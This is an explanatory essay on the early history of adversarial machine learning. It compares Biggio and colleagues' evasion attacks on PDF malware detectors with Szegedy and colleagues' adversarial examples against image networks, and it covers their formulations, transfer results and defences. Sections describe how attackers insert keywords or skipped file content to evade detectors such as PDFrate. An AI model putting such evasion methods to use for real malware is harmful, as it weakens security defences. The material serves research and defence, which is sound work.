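As in Šrndić and Laskov's earlier test, the attacker could only add content. The PDF format makes this easy, because a file can contain several successive versions of the document. The limit on added keywords ranged from 0 to 50.

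For each budget, they set the detector's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files, then measured the share of malicious files it missed. Each test set contained only about 250 legitimate files, so 0.5% is roughly one false alarm. The threshold, and therefore the measured error rate, may have depended heavily on one or two unusual files. Averaging over five splits reduces this problem but does not remove it.

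Linear SVMs did worst. An attacker with perfect knowledge could almost always evade them by adding 5 to 10 keywords, however strongly training had penalized errors. As expected under an L1 limit, the attack kept adding the keyword with the most favourable weight until its count reached the cap. That keyword was usually /Linearized, which marks a file arranged for fast viewing over the web.

The attack also evaded RBF SVMs, but it needed more changes than it did against linear SVMs. The belief that nonlinear classifiers were safer was therefore partly right for these files. Some of the apparent security, however, came from the search getting stuck. When Biggio and colleagues added the mimicry term with λ = 500, an attacker with perfect knowledge evaded an RBF SVM with γ = 1 significantly more often. The same term made attacks on linear SVMs less successful, because it led the attacker away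 from the most direct route with no offsetting benefit.

Without mimicry, the limited-knowledge attacks succeeded only slightly less often than attacks with perfect knowledge. Each surrogate was trained on 100 files labeled by the target, which had itself been trained on five times as many. Using the files' true labels gave similar results because the targets classified almost all of them correctly.

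These conditions favoured the attacker. The surrogate's training files came from the test set, so they had the same origin as the target's training data. The attacker also knew the exact features and the type of classifier. The experiment shows that keeping the trained model secret offers little protection when the attacker knows everything else, but it does not show how well an attacker would do with data from elsewhere or a different type of surrogate.

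When the attacker had limited knowledge, mimicry clearly helped against neural networks but brought no significant improvement against RBF SVMs, according to the 2014 chapter by Biggio and colleagues. It had been expected to be especially useful in this setting because it keeps the search in regions where the surrogate is more reliable.

### Why neural networks looked much safer

Without mimicry, the neural networks seemed far more robust than either kind of SVM. This was surprising because the method in principle applied just as well to the networks, since the attacker could compute their gradient exactly.

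Biggio and colleagues attributed the result to the network's output being almost flat far from the decision boundary, where many malicious files start. For most of these files, the search essentially stopped after a few steps, and for many it could not properly begin. Adding the mimicry term gave the search a direction that did not depend on the network's output. Attackers then evaded the networks much more often, with either perfect or limited knowledge.

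The algorithm itself contributed to the problem. It rescales the gradient to length one, so the factor g(1 − g) has no effect on the direction of a step when the attacker uses the score alone. But the factor still makes the improvement from each step tiny, which can trigger the stopping rule. An attacker could avoid this difficulty by lowering the weighted sum inside the final sigmoid instead of the output, since the two always rise and fall together. This would not help where the hidden units are also flat, and the paper reports no test of this approach.

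The networks therefore appeared robust only because the search failed to find evasive inputs that existed within the attacker's budget. Han and Rubinstein (2017), in *Adequacy of the Gradient-Descent Method for Classifier Evasion Attacks*, found the same weakness in attacks on RBF SVMs. Rubinstein had also co-written the 2014 chapter. Han and Rubinstein varied γ, which controls how quickly the kernel shrinks with distance, and gave an attack without a mimicry term 30 steps to change each digit's label.

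When the classifier had to distinguish 3s from 4s, the attack turned 3s into 4s as follows:

| γ | Accuracy on unaltered digits | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 99.5% | 100% |
| 0.05 | 99.5% | 53.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.8% | 5.3% |

The attack always succeeded against linear SVMs. Raising γ made the RBF classifier much harder to attack without reducing its accuracy on ordinary digits. Han and Rubinstein attributed this to the nearly flat regions that a large γ creates between the classes, where the search can stall or even move away from the boundary.

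They presented a well-chosen γ as a defence against gradient descent, but their own results show that the defence is narrow. They also trained SVMs to recognize all ten digits and attacked them by lowering the ratio between the scores of the two leading classes. With γ = 0.5, ordinary gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time, while the new method succeeded every time with changes of similar size. A low success rate for one kind of search is therefore poor evidence that a classifier is secure.

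### Attacking a detector in use

Biggio and colleagues measured evasion on lists of keyword counts. They described how to add the keywords to a real file, for example by inserting comments or new pages, but did not report testing any altered files. In 2014 Šrndić and Laskov, in *Practical Evasion of a Learning-Based Classifier*, tested altered files against PDFrate, an online service that scored how likely each submitted PDF file was to be malicious.

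PDFrate used a random forest, a collection of 1,000 decision trees that vote on each file. Such a classifier has no useful gradient, so Šrndić and Laskov attacked an RBF SVM as a surrogate. They knew 135 of PDFrate's 202 features and could directly change 68 of them by inserting text into a part of the file that PDF readers skip but PDFrate's simpler software scanned. A separate analysis service confirmed that the altered files were still malicious.

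Šrndić and Laskov started with 100 malicious files that PDFrate had already seen in training. All but three had scores of 100%. The attack lowered the median score to between 29% and 34%, depending on the surrogate's training data. The less well-informed surrogate was trained on files they had collected themselves. It correctly classified only 61% of PDFrate's training files, but attacks based on it still worked. This is much stronger evidence that surrogate attacks work than the 2013 experiment provided, because the surrogate was a different type of model from the target and, in this case, was trained on different data.

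The search also treats features as independent, but in a real file they often affect one another, a problem that had been largely hidden when the features were keyword counts. For one file, the algorithm's target values included a size of −426,760 bytes, a version number of −4, and an author's name that had length zero but contained eleven characters. Šrndić and Laskov made whatever changes they could and accepted a file that only approximated the target. This was usually good enough, although a simpler mimicry attack that copied features from legitimate files did almost as well, with median scores of 28% to 42%.

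### Limits and proposed defences

Biggio and colleagues acknowledged that their method needs a classifier whose score changes smoothly. For decision trees and classifiers that compare an input with its nearest training examples, they suggested replacing the gradient with a search guided by something like the mimicry term.

The attacker must also be able to turn the altered features back into a real object. This is fairly easy with keyword counts but harder with other features. For example, some detectors count short overlapping sequences of bytes, and there may be no working file with exactly the counts the attacker needs. Biggio and colleagues proposed changing the real object at every step of the search, keeping its features as close as possible to the search path. They also expected that attackers could build better surrogates by choosing the training data more carefully or averaging several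 classifiers.

They mainly suggested that defenders draw the boundary more tightly around the legitimate examples. Training could penalize "blind spots", regions with little data that the classifier still labels legitimate. An attacker would then have to imitate legitimate files closely, which may be impossible for a file that must still contain a working exploit. They also suggested modelling the attacker's likely behaviour or adding attack samples to the training data. They warned that better security would probably mean more false alarms. They tested none of these defences in the paper.

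Later experiments showed serious weaknesses in two of the proposals. Šrndić and Laskov tested training on attack samples, which PDFrate's designers had also recommended. It worked well against the attack that produced the samples, but accuracy fell below 10% against a different attack.

Biggio and Roli describe a 2017 test of tighter boundaries on the vision system of the iCub humanoid robot. The system used a deep network to extract features from an image and an SVM to identify the object. The defence rejected images whose features were too far from those of the training examples. It stopped attacks that made small changes to an image, but larger changes made the features indistinguishable from those of the attacker's chosen object, even though the image still looked nothing like that object.

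## How did deep-learning researchers find adversarial examples?

Biggio and colleagues set out to fool classifiers, whereas Christian Szegedy's team at Google found adversarial examples while trying to build something else, and at first took them for a bug. This history comes from people close to the work, whose accounts were given years later and differ in places.

Drago Anguelov, who led the team, gives the most detailed account in *Drago Anguelov*, an episode of the podcast Gradient Dissent from about 2022. He recalls that they wanted an object detector, a program that marks where an object is in a picture. They already had networks that could tell whether a picture contained a cat. Their director, Hartmut Neven, suggested backpropagating the "cat" signal through the network to the image, which should have highlighted the pixels responsible for the answer.

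Szegedy tried this and reported that it did not work. The picture looked unchanged, but the network now labelled it something else, such as a giraffe. Anguelov says that Szegedy spent perhaps two months debugging, partly because Google's training software was unwieldy, and that he reproduced the effect on handwritten digits. The team concluded only then that nothing was wrong with the code.

Ian Goodfellow, a co-author of the 2013 paper who was then at the University of Montreal, tells the story a little differently. A slide from his Berkeley lecture, *Adversarial Examples and Adversarial Training* (Goodfellow, 2016), is headed "Turning Objects into 'Airplanes'". Chadha (2020) gives the story behind it in *What are adversarial examples?*, notes on Goodfellow's Stanford lecture. Szegedy wanted to understand how his network worked, so he used the gradient to change a picture of one object until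 the network recognized it as another. He expected to see the object change, but the final picture looked almost exactly like the first.

Both accounts describe the same calculation and differ only on its purpose. Anguelov's is probably more reliable, since he managed the work and Goodfellow was in another city.

The accounts also differ on the date. Szegedy gave it as 2011 in an undated interview with Scale AI, whereas Anguelov puts the discovery at "2013 or so". Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, says that his earliest written record of Szegedy's work is a 2012 email from his doctoral supervisor, Yoshua Bengio. Anguelov's date therefore looks too late, but the discovery could still have been in either 2011 or 2012. If it was in 2011, Szegedy must have used an earlier network than the 2012 one behind the paper's ostrich examples.

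Szegedy said he then left the examples unpublished for "more than a year, or almost two years". He and his manager had planned a paper with a title like "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", but he was "too lazy" to write it. The joint paper that Zaremba proposed was meant to cover several odd properties of networks, but some of the other contributors withdrew their parts because they did not find them interesting enough, which left a paper mostly about adversarial examples. Szegedy said that if he had foreseen this, he would have written it with Zaremba or alone, and called it "Adversarial Examples". The paper's main section is headed "Blind Spots in Neural Networks", after the title he had planned earlier.

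Goodfellow says he coined the term "adversarial examples" while helping to write the paper. At the time it meant a real image with a small or imperceptible change. He now prefers a broader definition that covers any input an attacker has designed to cause a mistake, even if the change is large or the attempt fails. He points out that if only successful attempts counted, the error rate on adversarial examples would always be 100%.

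### What do the units of a network respond to?

The joint paper began with a question about how to interpret networks. Researchers often tried to find out what a unit does by collecting the images that activate it most strongly. If those images all show white flowers, the unit seems to detect white flowers. Two of the co-authors had done related work. Rob Fergus had developed ways to visualize what the layers of an image classifier respond to, and Goodfellow had measured how steadily single units respond when an object moves or rotates.

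Szegedy and colleagues doubted that single units were the right thing to study. They wrote φ(x) for the list of activations that an image x produces in one layer. The images that most activate unit i are those with the largest values in the i-th entry of that list. Szegedy and colleagues instead chose a random direction v, which mixes all the units, and looked for the images with the largest values of φ(x)·v.

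The images found using random directions seemed to have as much in common as those found using individual units. In a photograph classifier, individual units picked out white flowers or round green and yellow objects, and random directions picked out white dogs or dogs with brown heads. The paper concludes that the meaning lies in the space of activations as a whole and that the individual units have no special status.

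This evidence is weak, because the authors judged the groups of images by eye. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, written for a statistics reading group at Carnegie Mellon University, Cosma Shalizi points out that people are very good at finding themes in random collections. In one earlier experiment, people shown random lists of words came up with themes such as "related to motel service". Shalizi wanted to know how much meaning people would find in an equally large group of randomly chosen images, a comparison missing from "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks".

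Another limitation of collecting images in this way is that it covers only ordinary images from the data set, so it doesn't show what the network does with any others. In the second half of the paper, the researchers investigated this by using an optimizer to construct new images close to the old ones.

### The search for the smallest change

A network that generalizes well can recognize a bus from an angle that was not in its training data. Researchers who tried to explain this ability assumed that the network also had an easier one. If x is a picture of a bus, the network should label every picture within some small distance of x "bus" too, since a change too faint to see cannot turn a bus into anything else. Szegedy and colleagues note that many kernel methods rely on this kind of smoothness, and their main result is that deep networks lack it.

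To show this, they looked for the nearest picture with a wrong label. Formally, the problem is to

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

Here x is the original image, as a list of m pixel values, and r is the list of changes to those values. The function f returns the network's label, and l is a wrong label chosen in advance, such as "ostrich". The quantity to minimize, ‖r‖₂, is the L2 length of r. The last condition keeps every pixel within its range, so the result is still an image.

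A label has no slope to follow, so the authors replaced the condition f(x + r) = l with a quantity that changes smoothly:

minimize c|r| + loss(x + r, l), subject to x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

The search adjusts the pixels to lower the loss for the wrong label l, using the same loss function that trains the network. For a classifier that outputs probabilities, the loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability of l. The loss is 6.9 when the network gives "ostrich" a probability of 0.1%, 0.7 at 50% and 0.01 at 99%.

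The logarithm helps with the flat outputs that had stalled the security group's attack on neural networks. Even when the network is almost certain that the picture shows a bus, the logarithm of the probability of "ostrich" still changes almost as fast as the underlying score.

The constant c sets the price of changing the image. Suppose that a linear classifier gives the wrong label a probability of 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), where z starts at −3 and rises by 2 for every unit of distance in the best direction. The label flips at z = 0, after a distance of 1.5. Minimizing the sum for three different prices gives:

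| Price c | Distance moved | Probability of the wrong label |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.95 | 25% |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 2.6 | 90% |

When the penalty weight c is 1.5, the search stops before the label changes. At 0.2, it changes the image more than necessary. The smallest successful change comes from the highest c at which the label still flips, and the researchers found it by trying different values. The paper describes a search for the "minimum c", which is the wrong way round, since a c close to zero barely limits the change.

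For each value of c, they minimized the sum with box-constrained L-BFGS, a standard optimization algorithm. Ordinary gradient descent uses only the slope at the current point. L-BFGS also compares the last few gradients to estimate how the slope is changing, which lets it take longer and better-aimed steps. The box constraint keeps each pixel within its permitted range.

This procedure finds the exact minimum when the loss is convex, as it is in the linear example. A neural network's loss is generally not convex, so the search may return a larger change than necessary. The distances in the paper are therefore upper limits on the smallest change needed, and some adversarial examples may lie closer to the original images.

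### Ostriches and cars

The best-known results come from AlexNet, a network that sorts photographs into 1,000 categories. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet image-recognition competition with it in 2012. Sutskever also co-wrote the adversarial examples paper.

Szegedy and colleagues altered photographs that AlexNet had labelled correctly so that it labelled them all "ostrich, *Struthio camelus*". They say they chose the printed examples strictly at random. They had to magnify the changes tenfold in print to make them visible.

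They measured distortion as the root mean square change per pixel value:

√(Σ(x′ᵢ − xᵢ)² / n)

where x′ is the altered image and n is the number of values. This is the L2 distance divided by √n. Over 64 images, the average distortion was 0.0065. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, that is a typical change of less than two brightness levels.

A second experiment used a network with about a billion weights, which Google had trained without labels on some 10 million images from YouTube videos. The researchers added a simple classifier on top to decide whether an image showed a car. They could again alter pictures of cars slightly so that the classifier no longer recognized them as cars.

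The paper reports that, for every network and every image tried, the search found an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. Measurements support this for digits, but the evidence for photographs consists mainly of the printed examples and one average.

### Digits and linear classifiers

The digit experiments used MNIST, which has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits. The researchers trained six classifiers to recognize all ten digits, then found the average distortion needed to make each one misclassify every training image.

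Three of the six models were linear softmax classifiers, which compute a weighted sum of the pixels for each digit and convert the ten sums into probabilities. They differed in the amount of weight decay, a penalty on large weights during training. Two were neural networks with two hidden layers. The last used an autoencoder, a network that learns features by reconstructing its own input, with a softmax classifier on top.

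| Classifier | Error on unaltered test digits | Average minimum distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, weight decay 0.0001 | 7.4% | 0.062 |
| Linear, weight decay 0.01 | 9.4% | 0.10 |
| Linear, weight decay 1 | 20% | 0.14 |
| Network, two layers of 100 units | 1.64% | 0.058 |
| Network, two layers of 200 units | 1.54% | 0.065 |
| Autoencoder with 400 units | 1.9% | 0.086 |

A distortion of 0.06 is about 15 levels out of 255, nine times the figure for AlexNet, so the change to a digit is easier to see, although the digit stays readable. An AlexNet image contains about 150,000 values, compared with 784 for a digit. The total change, measured by L2 distance, is therefore larger for a photograph (about 2.5) than for a digit (about 1.7), but it is spread over so many values that nobody notices it.

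The table also suggests that the effect depends little on depth. The first linear classifier has no hidden units, yet fooling it took about as much distortion as fooling the two networks. Heavier weight decay made the linear classifiers harder to fool, but the most resistant of them misread one in five unaltered digits. Szegedy and colleagues nevertheless stated their conclusions in terms of deep networks.

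Random noise does far less damage than a calculated change. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" reports a test in which Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1, the full range from black to white, made the digits hardly readable. A classifier still got 51% of them right. With adversarial changes of about 0.06, accuracy was zero.

Geometry accounts for much of the difference. When the score is linear, the most effective change lies along the gradient, whereas a random change typically has only about 1/√n of its length in that direction, where n is the number of input values. A digit image has 784 pixels, so random noise has to be about √784, or 28, times as strong as the calculated change to move the score as far. For an AlexNet image, the factor is almost 400.

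### Do the examples fool other networks?

The researchers had expected the exact form of the smallest change needed to fool a network to depend on chance in training. A network starts from random weights, so two training runs on the same data end with different weights. If each network had its own errors, an image built to fool one should rarely fool another.

The researchers showed each of the six MNIST classifiers the images built against the other five. Images built against the larger neural network fooled the smaller one 20.3% of the time, and images built against the smaller network fooled the larger one 6.6% of the time. Both networks classified all the original images correctly, even after the researchers added Gaussian noise of 0.1, which was stronger than either set of adversarial changes.

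Images built against the linear classifier with the heaviest weight decay transferred best to the nonlinear classifiers. They fooled the two neural networks almost half the time and the autoencoder 34.4% of the time. These images were also the most heavily altered, with a distortion of 0.14, but Gaussian noise with a distortion of 0.3 caused error rates of at most 5% on the same three classifiers.

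Some of the other figures overstate how well the attacks transferred. That same heavily penalized linear classifier misclassified 21.1% of the images built against the smaller neural network, but it had already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered training images, so the attack did not transfer at all in this case.

The six classifiers had all learned from the same images, so a flaw in those images might explain why they shared errors. To test this, Szegedy and colleagues divided the MNIST training set into two halves of 30,000 images each. They trained networks A and B on the first half and network C on the second. A and C had the same design, with two layers of 100 units, while B had layers of 123 and 456 units. Each network misclassified about 2% of the unaltered test digits.

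The researchers then built adversarial examples from the test digits. They tested these at the minimum distortion, about 0.06, and again with the same changes amplified to 0.1.

| Built against | Tested on | Errors at about 0.06 | Errors at 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | B (same data, different design) | 26.2% | 98% |
| A | C (different data, same design) | 5.9% | 43% |
| B | A (same data, different design) | 6.25% | 96% |
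| B | C (different data, different design) | 5.1% | 22% |
| C | A (different data, same design) | 8.2% | 27% |
| C | B (different data, different design) | 8.2% | 50% |

Gaussian noise of 0.06 caused errors of 2.2–2.6% on the three networks, and noise of 0.1 caused 2.6–2.8%.

The unamplified results for different data are only slightly above those for noise. They may also rest on few images. The error rates in that column all match whole numbers of images out of 256, which suggests a sample of that size. The 5.9% would then be 15 misclassified images, and about 5 would have been misclassified anyway.

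The amplified results are much more convincing. C misclassified 43% of the images built against A, compared with 2.7% of images with noise of the same strength, although A and C shared no training images. The smallest change moves an image only just across the first network's boundary. If the second network's boundary is slightly further along, the image doesn't reach it, but a longer step in the same direction may cross it.

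Adversarial images transferred better between networks that shared training data than between networks that shared a design. At a distortion of 0.1, images built against A fooled B, which had the same training data, almost every time. They fooled C, which had the same design, less than half the time. Images built against C fooled B more often than they fooled A.

Both halves came from the same collection, so the experiment shows that the errors do not depend on particular training images, but not what would happen with digits from another source. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" also contains no MNIST results for convolutional networks, the type that includes AlexNet, and no transfer test between photograph classifiers.

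Based on these results, the researchers suggested adding adversarial examples to the training data. In a first trial on MNIST, training on them lowered the error on ordinary digits.

### How much can each layer amplify a change?

Szegedy and colleagues also looked for the source of the instability in the network's weights. They asked how much each layer could enlarge a small change on its way to the output. The answer for layer k is its Lipschitz constant, the smallest number Lₖ such that

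‖φₖ(x + r) − φₖ(x)‖ ≤ Lₖ‖r‖

for every input x and every change r. If Lₖ is 3, the layer can move two inputs at most three times as far apart as they were. Because each layer feeds the next, the whole network can enlarge a change by at most L₁ × L₂ × … × L_K, where K is the number of layers.

Most layers in AlexNet multiply their input by a matrix of weights W, add constants and replace negative results with zero. The last two steps never move two points further apart, so the layer's Lipschitz constant is at most the largest singular value of W, which is the greatest factor by which W can stretch any vector. For convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the image, "Intriguing properties of neural networks" calculates this factor from the Fourier transforms of the filters.

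Their limits on how much each layer of AlexNet could enlarge a change were 2.75, 10, 7, 7.5 and 11 for the five convolutional layers, and 3.12, 4 and 4 for the three fully connected layers. All of them are above 1, so even the first layer may enlarge a change. The product of all eight limits is about 790,000, not counting the layers that rescale the activations.

A small limit would prove that a network is safe from small changes. If the whole network had a limit of 1 and an image's highest score were 4 points above the next, no change with an L2 length below about 2.8 could alter the label. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" stresses that a large limit leaves room for adversarial examples but does not show that there are any.

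Multiplying the layers' limits can also greatly overstate how much a network can amplify a change to its input. Suppose one layer multiplies the first of two features by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer can stretch a change tenfold, so the combined limit is 100, but together the two layers return every positive input unchanged.

The size of the limit is also hard to interpret on its own. Halving all the weights and constants in AlexNet's last layer would halve the limit to 395,000. But it would halve the differences between the scores too, so every image would keep its label and every adversarial example would still work.

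Shalizi found the Lipschitz argument "not very persuasive" because the constant describes the worst case anywhere in the space of inputs, while adversarial examples occur close to real images. "Intriguing properties of neural networks" acknowledges that the argument also does not explain why different networks make the same errors. The paper suggests penalizing the upper bounds on the constant during training, but does not report trying it.

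### Why would a good classifier have such errors?

AlexNet classified new photographs better than any earlier system, yet it seemed to misclassify a nearly identical version of every photograph the researchers tried. If AlexNet had learned what a bus looks like, a change that nobody could see should not have made it confuse a bus with an ostrich.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples are so improbable that they almost never appear in a test set, but that they are dense, like the rational numbers, so there is one close to nearly every image. They said they did not know how often such examples occur and left the question to future research.

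The first part of this answer is sound but incomplete. A test set measures average error over naturally occurring images, so a network can score well on it while making errors on images that hardly ever occur. Members of Shalizi's reading group made the same observation. One, Martin Azizyan, noted that a classifier could misclassify every input in a dense set without affecting its average error.

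The comparison with rational numbers fits less well. There are irrational numbers between any two rationals, so the rationals never fill an interval. The networks in the paper have continuous scores, so if the wrong class has the highest score for some image, it also has the highest score for every image close enough to that one. Each such example therefore lies inside a region of errors. The amplified digits suggest that these regions are not very small. When the changes were about two-thirds larger, the network they had been built against still misclassified every image. If the regions were tiny, many of the larger changes should have carried the images past them.

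The reading group suggested other explanations. David Choi suggested that the effect might be common to all classifiers in very high dimensions. Most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies close to its surface, so unless the classes are very far apart, most points will be close to some boundary. Shalizi thought the network might be doing exactly what its designers had trained it to do. Even 10 million training images leave huge gaps in a space with so many dimensions, and training does not penalize a network for how it behaves in the gaps. Neither idea explains by itself why networks trained on different images make the same mistakes.

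In December 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy proposed a different explanation in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*: the networks are vulnerable because they behave too much like linear classifiers.

A month earlier, Shalizi had wondered what adversarial examples would look like for other kinds of classifier and written that someone should try the experiment on a support vector machine, although Biggio and colleagues had published such an experiment fourteen months before.

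## Did the two groups find the same thing?

The two groups solved almost the same mathematical problem. For a linear classifier, their searches can follow the same path and differ only in where they stop. Their evidence differs more, because Biggio and colleagues measured how easily an attacker could evade a detector, while Szegedy and colleagues showed how small a change to an ordinary photograph could make an accurate network fail.

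### Two versions of one problem

Biggio and colleagues limited how far the attacker could move the input and looked for the lowest score within that distance:

minimize g(x), subject to d(x, x⁰) ≤ d_max

Szegedy and colleagues chose the wrong label in advance and looked for the shortest move that produced it:

minimize ‖r‖₂, subject to f(x + r) = l

The first is a maximum-confidence attack and the second a minimum-distance attack. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) describes both as one problem with two quantities to minimize: the size of the change, and a loss that falls as the classifier becomes more confident in a wrong answer. An attacker can reduce one by accepting more of the other. In 2013, each group fixed one quantity and minimized the other.

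A classifier with two features shows the trade-off. Let

g(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 5

and start at x⁰ = (2, 1), where the score is 6 + 4 − 5 = 5. The gradient is (3, 4) everywhere and has length 5, so each unit of distance directly against it lowers the score by 5. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, give a formula for the smallest L2 change that takes an input to a linear classifier's boundary:

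r = −g(x⁰)w / ‖w‖²

Here r is (−0.6, −0.8), which has length 1 and reaches the boundary at (1.4, 0.2). Any further step in that direction changes the label. An attacker with a budget of 2 continues to (0.8, −0.6), where the score is −5. This point is on the wrong side of the boundary, as far from it as the starting point was.

| Distance | Attacker's aim | Change | End point | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
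| L2 | Smallest change | (−0.6, −0.8) | (1.4, 0.2) | 0 |
| L2 | Lowest score, budget of 2 | (−1.2, −1.6) | (0.8, −0.6) | −5 |
| L1 | Smallest change | (0, −1.25) | (2, −0.25) | 0 |
| L1 | Lowest score, budget of 2 | (0, −2) | (2, −1) | −3 |

Under L1 the attacker changes only x₂, because each unit of change to x₂ lowers the score by 4, while the same change to x₁ lowers it by 3. In this example, the attacker's aim determines where the search stops, and the distance measure determines its direction and so whether the attack makes a few large changes or many small ones.

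The two methods match less closely when the score is nonlinear, because the nearest point on the boundary and the lowest-scoring point within the allowed distance may lie in different directions. But they can still start in the same gradient direction. Suppose a network with two classes computes a weighted sum h(x) and outputs g = s(h), the probability that a file is malicious. Lowering g uses the gradient g(1 − g)∇h. Lowering the loss for the label "legitimate", −log(1 − g), uses the gradient g∇h. Both gradients point along ∇h and differ only in length.

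The two groups used different optimizers, but this was not a difference of principle either. Biggio and colleagues chose plain gradient descent, having listed L-BFGS, the algorithm used at Google, among the methods that could solve their problem.

Their mimicry term is a real difference, since nothing in Szegedy and colleagues' formula draws the input towards known examples of the wrong class. Szegedy and colleagues could also choose among many wrong labels, whereas a malware detector has only one. This second difference may matter little for large images. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) found that forcing a particular wrong label required only slightly more change than causing any error, and that the gap narrowed as images got larger.

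The two kinds of result can also be converted into each other. For each malicious file, we can list the smallest number of added keywords that lets it evade the detector. If the search always finds this number, the height of the security evaluation curve at a budget of 10 is the share of files whose number is at most 10. The average distortion that Szegedy and colleagues reported is the mean of the same kind of list, with one distortion for each image.

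Biggio and Roli object that minimally altered examples give guarantees only against an average amount of change. This is a fair criticism of a paper that reports only the average, but the full list of smallest changes would give the whole curve of accuracy against amount of change. The benchmark *AttackBench* (Cinà and colleagues, 2024) covers both families of attack and uses such curves to rank 102 attacks on a common scale.

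### Were the changes visible?

People often contrast the papers by saying that the changes were visible in the altered 3 but not in the altered school bus. The numbers support this contrast for photographs but not clearly for digits.

The digit attack could change an image by up to 5,000 grey levels in total, an average of 6.4 for each of the 784 pixels. The root-mean-square size of that change depends on how the attack spread it. On a scale from 0 to 1, it is 0.025 if spread evenly and 0.16 if about 20 pixels turn from black to white. The average smallest change that Szegedy and colleagues found for their neural networks on MNIST was about 0.06, which is within this range, so these figures don't show which change was larger. Converting 0.06 to grey levels doesn't show this either, because the total could be anywhere from about 720 to 12,000.

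The budget was also larger than the attack needed to change the label. Biggio and colleagues kept lowering the score after the label had changed, as their aim required. They printed the original 3, the first image that the SVM misclassified, and the final image. The second of these is the closest counterpart in their paper to a minimum-distance example, but they did not report its distance from the original.

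To judge the size of both groups' changes, we can compare them with the distances Goodfellow measured between real MNIST digits of different classes, leaving out the 1s because many look like 7s. The closest pair is a 7 and a 9 under L1, 19.9 apart, and a 4 and a 9 under L2, 2.83 apart. The security group allowed changes of up to 19.6, almost as large as the L1 gap. The deep-learning group's typical change to a digit, about 1.7 in L2, was 60% of the L2 gap, and the change needed to fool their most heavily penalized linear classifier, about 3.9, exceeded it. Most pairs of digits are much further apart than these closest pairs, but neither group's changes to digits were negligible.

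Photographs needed far less change per pixel. The average for AlexNet was 0.0065, or less than two grey levels out of 255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues found a similar contrast when they divided the L2 length of the change by that of the image. Their attack changed digits by 11–20%, small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 by 2–3%, and ImageNet photographs by 0.2–0.3%. A year after the original paper, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made the narrower claim in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) that the changes were indistinguishable to the eye "on some datasets, such as ImageNet".

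Digits and photographs differ in more than size, so comparing them cannot show that size is the cause. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues isolated the effect of size better by shrinking the same pictures to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels a side and training a separate network at each size. The change needed per pixel was generally smaller for larger pictures.

For example, they trained ResNet-50, a widely used image network, to recognize vegetable seeds and to resist adversarial examples. With images 64 pixels a side, a root-mean-square change of about 4 grey levels was enough to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. At 400 pixels a side, about 1.7 grey levels was enough. The total change, measured by L2, rose from about 1.7 to 4.6, but it was spread over 39 times as many values.

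*First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2018) gives a partial mathematical explanation. It proves that, for common networks with their initial random weights, sensitivity to small changes grows as the square root of the number of input values. By that rule, a network that takes AlexNet's photographs would be about 14 times as sensitive as one that takes digit images. In the 2013 experiments, the average change per value was about one-ninth as large for AlexNet as for the digit networks. This is roughly consistent, but those networks were trained and differed in many other ways. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the effect comes from the geometry of image data or from the design of the networks.

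The changes made in 2013 were therefore imperceptible in large part because the researchers chose large natural images. This comparison is limited, since the security paper showed a single 3 and a classifier with two classes, while the deep-learning figures are averages for classifiers with ten or 1,000. Root-mean-square change is also a rough guide to visibility, because a grey speck is easier to see on a blank background than inside a pen stroke. Visibility hardly matters for PDF files, because nobody looks at a keyword count.

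Keeping the change small served not only to hide it but also to ensure that the original label was still correct. If an attacker turns a 3 into a real 7, a classifier that answers "7" is right. In the malware experiment, the attacker could only add content, so the malicious code stayed in the file and the original label still applied. The digit attack with mimicry had no such safeguard, and its final image was a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so "7" was not clearly a mistake. Goodfellow writes that researchers limit the change because they need to know the right answer for an image that nobody has labelled, and he calls it a misconception that they do so to make the change imperceptible.

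### Comparing the transfer results

Both groups found that inputs built against one model could fool another, even when the two models were trained on different examples. Only the deep-learning group tested whether this also worked between different types of model, for example from a linear classifier to a neural network.

Attacks built on a surrogate model evaded PDF detectors almost as often as direct attacks did, but the smallest changes to a digit that fooled one network fooled another, trained on the other half of the data, only 5–8% of the time. Much of this gap could come from where each attack stopped.

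Suppose a second classifier in the two-feature example has learned slightly different weights:

g′(x) = 4x₁ + 3x₂ − 5

The second classifier gives the original input a score of 6. The minimum-distance input, (1.4, 0.2), scores 1.2, so the second classifier still labels it correctly. The attacker moved in the same direction to reach the input with a budget of 2, (0.8, −0.6), which scores −3.6 and fools both classifiers.

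In *Why Do Adversarial Attacks Transfer?* (2018), Demontis, Melis and colleagues treat this as a general advantage of maximum-confidence attacks, though these attacks require a larger change. They call the two objectives "substantially different" for this reason, although several of them, including Biggio and Roli, later co-wrote the paper that combines the objectives in one formula. The two descriptions are compatible, because two points on the same trade-off can differ greatly in practical value.

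Szegedy and colleagues came close to a fixed-budget attack when they amplified their changes to digits, which made the changes transfer much more often. But they kept the direction of the shortest route to the boundary and did not search again for the most confident error at the new distance. The amplified change was about as large as the L2 distance between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9.

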